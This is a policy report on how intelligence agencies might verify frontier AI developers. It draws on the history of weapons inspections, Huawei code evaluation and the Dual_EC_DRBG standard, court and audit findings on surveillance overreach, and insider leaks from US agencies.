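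With this help, inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Hospitals would have needed only a tiny fraction of that. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had directed its weapons programmes, defected in August.

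From 1996 the inspectors also listened to Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding equipment and documents. They depended on foreign intelligence agencies to decode and translate much of what they recorded. In early 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. According to the Post, American technicians had hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. American officials said the eavesdropping they had arranged was meant to support the inspections.

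UNSCOM had already withdrawn its staff in December 1998, after years of Iraqi obstruction and shortly before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not cause the inspectors' departure. But they supported Iraq's longstanding claim that the inspectors were spies and made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments. Blix, who led the commission, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them the inspectors' findings in return.

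Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002. In the meantime, Western agencies had lost their best source of fresh evidence from inside the country. In October 2002, American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

An agency that placed staff inside an AI developer would face the same temptation to spy. UNSCOM's equipment gave access to one country's military communications, while a developer's servers may hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Foreign users and governments would have reason to suspect spying even if none took place, and the developer might lose them as customers.

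Intelligence can also be wrong. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received papers that appeared to show Iraq buying 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger. President George W. Bush told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA had asked for the American evidence in December 2002 but did not receive copies until February 2003.

IAEA staff compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger and searched the internet for the officials they named. One letter from 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The British government maintained that its claim was based on other intelligence, and an official British review in 2004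 supported it.

American agencies had held the papers for months. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that a State Department analyst had doubted them as soon as they arrived, but others still relied on the claim. The IAEA exposed the forgery because it had its own experts and eventually obtained the papers.

Someone accused on secret evidence rarely has this chance. In 2008, while investigating whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon, the IAEA told its board that it could not give Iran some of the relevant documents because governments had shown them to the agency without handing them over. A developer accused based on an intercepted email would face the same difficulty, and a rival or foreign service could forge such an email fairly easily.

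### The Huawei centre in Britain

The closest precedent for checking an AI developer is probably the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. Huawei, a Chinese company, sold equipment to British telephone networks, and the government feared that someone could use flaws in the equipment to spy on the networks or shut them down. Huawei agreed to let specialists at the centre examine its products and source code.

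Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, generally needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Parliament's intelligence committee questioned whether the centre was independent enough, and in 2014 the government created an oversight board. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board published a report every year. The accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

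In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. The NCSC attributed them to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, and thought any capable attacker could exploit them.

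However, the centre could not show that the code it inspected was the code in use. Telephone equipment runs binary code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector who finds the source code harmless learns little about the network if its binary code was compiled from different source code.

The inspector usually solves this by compiling the source code with the same compiler and settings as the manufacturer, then comparing the resulting binary with the one in the network. The two need not be identical, but the inspector must be able to explain every difference.

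Huawei's methods made this nearly impossible. The computers it used to build software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different results from the same source code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments. By 2018 Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could use that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment.

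The board therefore offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. It also cautioned that matching the source code to the binary would not show that the code was secure.

In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software.

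Huawei's ownership of the centre caused some friction. The company was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, although the board found that this did not affect the work. More seriously, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

Huawei's future in Britain depended on more than the centre's findings. In May 2020 the United States tightened its trade restrictions on the company. The NCSC feared that the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. The government then decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

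The AI model that outsiders test can likewise differ from the one customers use. An evaluator might test a model in May, and the company might release a slightly different one in June under the same name. In one respect, the check is easier than it was for Huawei, because model weights are a file, and a short mathematical fingerprint of the file would show whether two copies were identical.

But a matching fingerprint would not prove that the company's servers were running that file. The model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, which the company can change within hours. British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own buildings, whereas most customers of a frontier developer only send requests to its servers.

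Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the government could restrict its access to the British market. The White House accord includes no comparable penalty for the six companies that signed it.

### The NSA and the random-number standard

The history of a standard called Dual_EC_DRBG shows how the NSA's defensive and offensive duties can conflict.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 the standards body NIST approved four methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number to get another point, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

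The generator keeps a secret number, s. To produce output, it calculates the point sQ and releases most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates the point sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next value of s.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, they can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. They then multiply it by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives them the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces and may be able to read messages that depend on it.

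Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in August 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had kept such a number, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. But in September 2013, the New York Times reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this one. NIST advised people that month to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

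The damage extended to commercial products. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the method the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that someone had secretly altered the code of its firewalls, which used a version of the same generator. Outside researchers found that one of the changes replaced Q, which could have let the intruder read encrypted traffic. Others could therefore exploit a weakness that may have been meant for one agency.

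The NSA has also strengthened standards. In the 1970s it indirectly helped design the Data Encryption Standard, whose internal tables resisted an attack that outside researchers did not publish until 1990. But it persuaded IBM, the designer, to accept a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by guessing the key. In 2014, NIST's advisers concluded that NIST should keep consulting the NSA but hire enough cryptographers to judge the agency's advice and reject it when necessary.

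The Dual_EC_DRBG case is directly relevant to the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409. If the NSA set the benchmark's threshold too high, developers might release models that could find flaws in foreign systems, which would suit the agency's offensive work. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this. Dual_EC_DRBG was a public standard, and outsiders exposed its weakness within about 14 months, but nobody outside the government and its partners can examine the benchmark in the same way.

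### How far the comparisons hold

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in useful ways. Training requires huge, expensive and visible infrastructure, and governments could focus on the five to ten largest companies. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield concedes that the comparison would weaken if developers could train powerful models with less computing power or across scattered sites. Even if the comparison holds, it mostly helps with finding large training runs.

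Under the 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted the other's monitoring because it could monitor the other in return, and either could withdraw on six months' notice. An AI developer cannot monitor the NSA or check what the agency does with the developer's data. But the US government has legal power over American companies that it never had over the Soviet Union.

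American rules for other private industries may therefore be a better guide than arms control. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such schemes need competent leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. Fewer companies comply when any of these is weak. An intelligence agency could help check compliance, but it would not enforce the requirements.

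Speed is another problem. The table shows how long it took to settle several of the questions in these cases.

| Question | Starting point | First strong evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did new Soviet silos hold missiles? | 1973, when the US spotted them | Between 1973 and 1977 | Early 1977: the US accepted that they did not |
| Did the Krasnoyarsk radar break the ABM Treaty? | About 1979, when construction began | July 1983 | October 1989: Soviet admission |
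| Did the Soviet Union keep making biological weapons? | 1975, when the ban took effect | October 1989 | 1992: Russian admission |
| Was the Niger evidence genuine? | October 2002, when the US embassy received it | March 2003 | March 2003: the IAEA rejected it |
| Was Dual_EC_DRBG safe to use? | 2006, when NIST approved it | August 2007 | 2014: NIST withdrew it |
| Did Huawei's inspected code match the code in use? | 2010, when the centre opened | By 2018, for one product | 2020: eight builds matched |

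All of these cases took at least a year except the Niger papers, which took five months. Frontier developers often release several models in a year, so a verifier working at the usual pace would reach its verdict after most customers had moved to a newer model.

The Huawei centre's experience suggests a partial remedy. In 2019 its staff and the NCSC agreed that rebuilding the process by which Huawei turned source code into products would be better than trying to match products one by one. A verifier of AI developers could likewise check whether a company's release process reliably blocks untested models and records every change, then sample individual releases to see whether staff follow the process.

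## Court rulings and audits on surveillance beyond legal limits

An intelligence agency that checked AI developers would hold some of their test records and staff files, and perhaps their users' conversations. Courts, legislators and auditors have found three kinds of overreach in how agencies handled similar material. The first is deliberate abuse, in which officials knowingly ignore a legal limit or watch people they have no legitimate reason to watch. The second is reuse, in which an agency collects data for one purpose and uses it for another. The third is compliance error, an unintended breach such as a badly designed search or a failure to delete old files.

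### Telegrams, watch lists and COINTELPRO

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church began a broad investigation of American intelligence agencies. One programme it exposed, SHAMROCK, began in August 1945, when the Army asked three telegraph companies for copies of international telegrams. The NSA took over the programme after the agency was created in 1952. No court approved the programme. The companies worried about prosecution, and the defence secretary reassured them in 1947.

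Through SHAMROCK, the Army originally sought foreign governments' coded messages. In the 1960s some of the telegraph companies began to supply telegrams on magnetic tape, which the NSA searched by computer for messages to and from Americans on its watch lists. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The defence secretary ended the programme in May 1975, while Congress was investigating. SHAMROCK is a clear case of access granted for one purpose being used for another, which the companies' consent did not prevent.

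The watch lists belonged to a second programme, MINARET. From 1967 the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave the NSA the names of Americans whose international messages they wanted to read. The stated purpose was to find threats to the president and foreign influence on protests. The lists grew to about 1,200 Americans, not counting a separate list for drug cases. Martin Luther King was on them, and documents released in 2013 showed that Senator Church was too. The NSA left its name off the reports so that readers could not trace them to the agency. The programme ended in 1973 after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned whether it was legal. NSA director Lew Allen publicly described the programme to the committee in 1975.

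Under COINTELPRO, which ran from 1956 to 1971, the FBI went beyond surveillance and worked to disrupt communist, civil-rights, white-supremacist and anti-war groups, claiming a general duty to protect national security. Agents tried to break up marriages, get people fired and start fights between rival groups. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The programme became public because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and mailed them to newspapers. The FBI formally ended it the next month, and a television reporter later sued for more of the records.

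MINARET and COINTELPRO were deliberate abuses. After the Church Committee's report, the Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees, the Attorney General issued guidelines for FBI investigations, and Congress passed FISA in 1978.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without the court orders that FISA required. He relied on his constitutional powers as commander in chief and on Congress's authorisation of force after the September 11 attacks. The NSA also began to collect telephone and internet records in bulk.

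In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the NSA's wiretapping programme lacked a sound legal basis. Senior officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme. The public learned about the wiretaps in December 2005 from the New York Times, which had held back the story for about a year after the White House objected. A federal judge ruled the programme unlawful in 2006. An appeals court threw out the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

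The officials deliberately bypassed the court, although their lawyers had told them they could. Congress responded mainly by changing the law. In 2008 it protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their help and created Section 702 of FISA. *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Section 702 as an effort to write key parts of the earlier programme into law.

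### Bulk telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From May 2006 the surveillance court created by FISA accepted that nearly all Americans' telephone records were relevant, since the NSA could not know in advance which ones it would need. Every day, telephone companies delivered records that contained the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said.

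The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed that test. Judge Reggie Walton found that nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked. The comparisons seem to have been a compliance error, but they had continued for more than two years, and the NSA had repeatedly misdescribed the system to the court.

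Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, concluded that the law did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

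A federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that a law allowing the government to collect "relevant" records did not let it collect everyone's phone records. Congress ended bulk collection the next month and required the NSA to request records connected to specific numbers instead. In 2018 the agency deleted three years of records because telephone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and it later abandoned the programme.

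A verification law with an equally vague term could have a similar result, because every conversation with a model is arguably relevant to whether its safeguards work.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Section 702 lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over foreign targets' messages without a warrant for each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) puts the number of targets in 2025 at about 349,823. The collected messages include some between targets and Americans. The NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center may search their holdings for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

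This programme's value is much better documented than that of the telephone records. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Officials say it has produced intelligence on ransomware attacks and contributed to the killing of al-Qaeda's leader in 2022.

Most of the known violations concern the FBI. According to the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), DOJ lawyers noticed a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an employee searched for a list of people under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. Some employees did not know they were searching Section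 702 data, because the FBI's systems included it by default.

In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the way the FBI conducted its searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA and NSA already required a written reason for each search about an American, but the FBI did not. The FBI then gave its staff a menu of ready-made reasons, and the violations continued.

In 2020 and 2021 FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but DOJ lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough connection to such influence. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's interpretation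 of the rules "unreasonably lenient".

Government lawyers had also disagreed about what the rules meant. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, highlighted an earlier inspector general's report that found this disagreement and poor communication had delayed reports of violations to the court.

Most of these searches look like compliance errors. In some, staff also reused messages collected for foreign intelligence to learn about Americans at protests. The inspector general does not attribute the searches to a COINTELPRO-style campaign against political opponents, though that difference may not matter much to a donor.

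The FBI made larger changes from 2021. Employees had to opt in to search Section 702 data, write their own justification and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. From 2022 the deputy director had to approve searches about politicians and journalists. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every FBI search about an American in advance and seldom allows the FBI to search the data solely for evidence of a crime. The act also required DOJ to audit every search that the FBI labelled as about an American, at least until April 2026 or until the FBI had its own auditing process.

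### Counting the searches

MeriTalk reported that the FBI's first published count, for the year to November 2021, was 3,394,053 searches. That count included repeated searches for the same person. In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) introduced a method that counts each search term once, which is closer to how the other agencies count, and said it would show both figures side by side (ODNI, 2023).

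| Year to November | All searches, with repeats | Unique search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The 204,000 figure comes from Fox News, and the counts of unique terms for 2021 to 2023 come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2023. The drop in 2022 partly reflects an unusually high count in 2021, because early that year the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of foreign hackers in a single investigation. Without those searches, the count would still have fallen by more than 80% by either counting method.

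The figures do not show how many Americans the FBI searched for. One person can have several search terms, such as a name, a telephone number and two email addresses. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50, which inflates the total. The total is also lowered when the FBI fails to mark a search as concerning an American. In 2021 alone, DOJ lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which had this error.

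The latest figure, 7,413 terms, is about 34% higher than the year before but still tiny compared with the 2021 figure. The FBI estimates that 3,934 of the terms concerned people under investigation and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned. It began tracking these two categories only in January 2025, a month into the reporting year.

The FBI also receives only a small part of the data, covering about 3% of targets in 2025. The NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre together used 7,724 terms to search message contents that year, up from 3,755 in 2023. The number of foreign targets has risen by half since 2021, so the fall in FBI searches does not mean the whole programme has shrunk.

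### The 2026 court ruling and the lapse of the law

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to search filters that agencies had built. An analyst who has lawfully opened a foreign target's messages can use these filters to show only those involving a particular American. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the New York Times reported that the court considered this a search for the American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm the report.

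The agencies had not treated filtering as a search, so it did not require the usual approval, justification or record. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says the Justice Department had already shut down one FBI filter in 2024, but the FBI then used a similar one. The NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools too.

The government has not released the opinion. The law required it to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, and two Democratic senators complained in October that it had missed the deadline, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported. DOJ has reportedly appealed against the ruling, but no result is public.

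Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. Congress extended it to 30 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and later to mid-June. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Some members wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, and Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director.

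Collection under Section 702 of FISA continued after the provision lapsed, because the law allows it until the court's annual approval runs out in March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate still risk fines of $250,000 a day. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes that the lapse also covers FISA's rules for targeting Americans abroad. Ordinary FISA wiretap orders are unaffected.

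In November, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before his party takes control of Congress in January. He calls it the "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep any renewal out of the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

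The courts may impose a warrant requirement first. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal court in New York held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for certain searches for information about Americans, even if the government collected the messages lawfully (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*). An appeals court heard the case on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026). If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, lawful collection would no longer justify every later search, which would also limit how agencies could reuse a developer's data.

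### Rulings in Europe

European courts have mostly examined whether the law itself contained enough safeguards. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, journalists and campaign groups challenged GCHQ's bulk interception of internet traffic, which they had learned about from the Snowden documents. GCHQ relied on a law from 2000 under which a minister signed the warrants.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2021 that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but that Britain's safeguards had been inadequate in three ways. Nobody independent of the government approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not specify which categories of search terms GCHQ would use. GCHQ staff did not need special internal approval before they searched for a particular person. The court found violations of the rights to privacy and free expression. By then Britain had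 passed a new law that requires a senior judge to approve such warrants.

British law allowed MI5 to obtain warrants for people's communications on condition that it restricted access to the material and deleted what it no longer needed. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, found serious failures to meet these conditions from late 2014 to April 2019. MI5 staff had identified problems by 2016, but the service did not tell the independent commissioner who oversaw it until February 2019.

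The tribunal ruled that some warrants were unlawful because ministers had approved them without adequate information about how MI5 stored data. It also criticised the Home Office for not asking more questions. However, it did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because it thought doing so would harm national security. The failures probably began as a compliance error, but the three years of silence about them are unlikely to have been accidental.

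In Germany, foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders challenged the law that let the BND, the foreign intelligence service, monitor foreigners' communications abroad. The government argued that the constitution's privacy protections did not apply to foreigners abroad. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that they did, and that the law lacked proper limits, protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent oversight. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 and created a body of senior judges and prosecutors to review the BND's surveillance in advance.

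American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans, which matters to AI developers because most of their users live outside the United States. A promise to follow the rules on US persons would not reassure a lawyer in Berlin who discusses her cases with an American chatbot.

### Spying on companies

The evidence about companies is weaker because much of it comes from leaked documents and few courts have tested it. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military and learning how to spy on Huawei's customers through its equipment. Staff in Banbury were checking Huawei's code with the company's permission during some of the same years.

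Intelligence agencies can also target companies that nobody suspects of anything, in order to get access to other people's communications. In 2015 The Intercept reported that GCHQ, working with the NSA, had hacked Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards, to steal the keys that protect mobile calls. Gemalto investigated and said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the agencies had attacked it, but denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale.

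The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad. The NSA could already obtain data from both companies through Section 702 orders. An agency with an agreed route into an AI developer's systems might therefore still look for a secret one.

The NSA gave Germany's BND lists of search terms to use on traffic the BND intercepted. In 2015, German media reported that some of the terms were aimed at European companies, including the group that became Airbus. An investigator appointed by the German government examined nearly 40,000 terms that the BND had eventually blocked and found that the NSA had clearly broken its agreement with Germany. The BND had been slow to notice what the NSA was asking for.

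American officials say that their agencies do not steal trade secrets to help American businesses. A 2022 executive order forbids collecting foreign companies' secrets for that purpose but allows collecting them to protect national security. An agency could therefore keep this promise and still use a foreign developer's secrets for a government AI project or to break into the developer's systems.

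American developers have more protection because they count as US persons. A Section 702 search for a developer's name would normally need the same approval as a search for an individual American. But this protection is weaker if an agency can reach the same messages by applying a filter without approval.

### Self-reporting and reform

The agencies reply that they report many violations themselves and that violations fell sharply after reform. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, highlights a 94% fall in FBI search terms between 2022 and 2025. That figure measures the volume of searches, which could fall without any change in how often staff broke the rules.

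The error rate is a better measure, and it also appears to have fallen. Fox News reported testimony from officials in 2023 that up to 30% of the 3.4 million searches in the year to November 2021 were "in error". In the year to April 2025, DOJ reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as about Americans and found 127 violations, or 1.4%. The drop is large even if the 30% figure is far too high.

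Most of the remaining violations were also minor. Of the 127 violations, 68 were searches that failed the legal test, and 37 of those were typing mistakes. In 18 cases the employee did not have enough facts to justify the search. The inspector general cautioned that the review covered only one year and relied on DOJ's own judgement of each search. He could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

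However, several officials feared that FBI staff had become so cautious that they were missing threats. A verifier with strict rules might likewise fail to look where it should.

The claim about self-reporting is only partly true. The government as a whole reported the violations to the court, as it must, but DOJ lawyers found nearly all of them. FBI field offices reported just four others that year. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found the same weakness in another part of the FBI's work, where the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches and admits that this probably undercounts them.

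The filters cast doubt on the statistics because auditors can't check a search that no one records, and it doesn't appear in the yearly count. For example, if FBI staff had run 1,000 unrecorded searches through filters in the year the inspector general studied, all without the required approval, the compliance rate would have been about 89% instead of 98.6%. The real number of unrecorded searches could be much lower or higher, and the public has no way to estimate it.

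Self-reporting has worked best where an agency has admitted that a programme exists and an outside court can demand explanations. It has done much less to expose programmes that officials wanted to hide. The public learned about COINTELPRO from burglars, the wiretaps after 2001 from a newspaper, and the bulk collection of telephone records from a leak. The surveillance court had known about the telephone records collection for seven years, but it heard only the government's side.

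### Which patterns could recur with developers' data

The equivalents in this table are inferences from the earlier cases. There is no evidence that an agency has done any of these things with data it received to check a developer's commitments.

| Earlier pattern | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|
| Voluntary handover grows and changes purpose (SHAMROCK) | A developer supplies samples of conversations to test its safeguards, and the agency later searches them for criminals or protesters |
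| Officials target critics (MINARET, COINTELPRO) | An agency looks up what a journalist or a whistleblower at the developer asked a chatbot |
| A vague word covers everything (telephone records) | The agency asks for all conversations because any of them might be relevant to safety |
| One bad decision affects thousands (FBI batch jobs) | An analyst uploads a list of users and searches all their conversations under one justification |
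| Staff search without a record (filters) | An analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise one user's conversations, and the system logs no search |
| Copies remain after their deletion date (MI5) | Conversations from an old test stay on a shared drive for years |
| A company is a route to its customers (Gemalto) | The agency uses a developer's security plans to get at its users' data |

Reuse and compliance errors seem the most likely problems. Neither requires malice, and both become easier as an agency stores more data. Groups opposing the renewal of Section 702 in the defence bill warn that AI tools make it easier to analyse Americans' data at scale. A human analyst would need years to read a million conversations, but a model could sort them by political opinion in hours. Deliberate abuse is probably rarer, but it could do more harm because people tell chatbots things about their illnesses,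 crimes and marriages that they would not have put in a telegram.

Section 702 might also reach some of this data already. The 2024 act widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help, which Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, called a "radical expansion" in testimony to Congress. A company that stores foreigners' conversations with its model could plausibly be among those businesses, although it is debatable whether the conversations count as communications under the law. If they do, an agency would not need a verification agreement to get a foreign target's conversations. An agreement that covered user data would mainly add access to the conversations of Americans and of foreigners who are not targets.

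## Investigations of leaks and thefts from agencies

An intelligence agency that obeyed every rule for handling a developer's data might still fail to keep it safe. Since 2010, American agencies have lost documents, hacking tools and personnel files to employees, contractors and foreign hackers. Official investigators have explained many of these losses in detail, although much of their evidence remains classified.

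### Insiders with more access than they needed

Edward Snowden, whose documents exposed the bulk collection of telephone records, worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. He tricked colleagues into giving him their login details and used his access as a systems administrator to search their personal drives. The committee says he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, nearly 11 months before newspapers published the first documents.

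The committee thought that fairly simple controls would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have detected bulk copying automatically, disabled removable storage for staff who didn't need it, and required a second person to approve transfers. The committee estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage and would eventually spend billions.

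These damage estimates are hard to check. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and most of its review is secret. Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden, called the review dishonest. The evidence on missing controls is stronger, because auditors later examined the NSA's efforts to fix the gaps.

The NSA drew up 40 security improvements after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven that seemed especially important. By August 2016 the NSA had effectively implemented two and partly implemented two. It had failed on the other three, which were to monitor users with special access, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.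 Agencies' claims about their own security therefore need outside checking as much as developers' claims do.

The FBI arrested another contractor, Harold Martin, in August 2016. He had worked for at least seven companies and had taken secret material home since the late 1990s. Agents seized six boxes of paper and about 50 terabytes of digital data, according to the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), though prosecutors had not yet established how much of the data was classified. Some of the papers were in his car, which he usually parked in his driveway. One document described operational plans he had no need to know.

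The judge who sentenced Martin to nine years in prison acknowledged that there was no evidence he had meant to pass the material on, DW reported. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* explains that the government often has to treat such material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes involved. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, kept secret files at home from 2010 to 2015. Prosecutors said his conduct forced the agency to drop important initiatives "at great economic and operational cost", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*.

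Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. From early 2022 he shared secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. The government caught him in April 2023, after the documents had spread to other websites. The documents revealed American spying on allies and weaknesses in Ukraine's air defences. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

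The Air Force's inspector general found that nobody monitored what the unit's staff printed and that night crews worked with little supervision. Colleagues had noticed Teixeira reading or taking notes on intelligence that had nothing to do with his job, but some deliberately didn't report everything they knew. The inspector general thought a full report could have ended the leak several months earlier.

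### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them or how much it took, so it is unclear which control failed. Some people suspected a link to Martin, but in October 2016 VOA News noted that nothing in the court filings explicitly connected him to the group.

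One of the tools exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft but not the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American government later blamed North Korea.

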